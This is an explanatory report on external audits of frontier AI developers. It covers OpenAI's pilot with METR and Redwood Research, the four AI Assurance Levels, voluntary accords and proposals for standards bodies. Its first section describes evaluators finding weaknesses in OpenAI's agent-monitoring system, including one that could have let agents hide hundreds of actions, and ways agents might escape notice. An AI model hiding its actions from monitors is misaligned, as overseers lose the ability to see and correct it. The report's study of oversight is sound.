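The first published findings came from a pilot that OpenAI ran before signing the November agreements. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

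The evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, so the findings describe the system as it was in July.

The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find a weakness before it leads to a known disaster. The researchers were checking an existing control, but they also identified ways agents could escape notice in the future. The pilot is weaker evidence that an assessor would notice a new kind of danger because, like most such tests, it began with a question that somebody already knew to ask.

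OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. Apollo has better terms because it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will not be able to tell the public about results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although one of the models in the July attack was internal-only.

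Evaluators with more access would also need more people to use it. The investigators of the July attack used AI agents to read the records, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Two researchers who could read every message in the company would face the same problem on a larger scale.

### Four levels of assurance

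*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) calls for outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards, with secure access to confidential information. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence they justify.

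| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information the company provides and speak mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | They see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
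| AAL-3 | They take still less on trust, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They have enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. It can include a model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. To rule out deception, auditors would need evidence that the company had not selected for them, which they cannot get if the company limits them to a list of approved employees.

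On this scale, OpenAI's November agreements probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The assessors see much confidential material, but each studies a narrow question and none is responsible for assessing the company as a whole. Accenture's access, as Anthropic describes it, would fit AAL-2 better if the evaluators can in fact follow decisions and speak to anyone.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that each finding should state the assumptions on which it depends and lapse when they no longer hold. For example, auditors might confirm that a test environment has no internet connection, provided that nobody changes the network. Any change would void the finding and prompt a new check. This could help staff anticipate risks, because they would know in advance which events should worry them. Like Gomez and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after incidents and automatic checks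 to the regular assessments.

The contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers may benefit if demand for audits grows. The proposal draws mostly on existing AI assessments and on other industries, and nobody has yet tested whether a higher level leads auditors to find more problems.

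### Voluntary audits, legal duties and who sets the standards

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed an accord at the White House that included a commitment to external auditors. According to the Associated Press, it also covers internal controls and a board committee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that the oversight is voluntary and leaves the companies considerable control over what outsiders examine and publish.

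OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for the accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. In thezvi's view, OpenAI may well have met that commitment, but he noticed that it did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. Auditors can check safety controls with much less access than Altman had promised.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty would stop a developer from ending outside scrutiny when it became inconvenient or public attention faded. It would not by itself determine what auditors may see, and if developers choose and pay their own auditors, the conflicts of interest raised in the open letter will remain.

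Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to create their own body to set AI safety standards, without government oversight. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies understand their own systems and can probably agree on rules for access faster than a legislature could, but they would also decide how closely outsiders may examine them.

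Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of body, a non-profit modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. It could also require a minimum level of access in every audit, so that an auditor who insisted on speaking freely to staff would not lose the work to one who accepted a list of interviewees.
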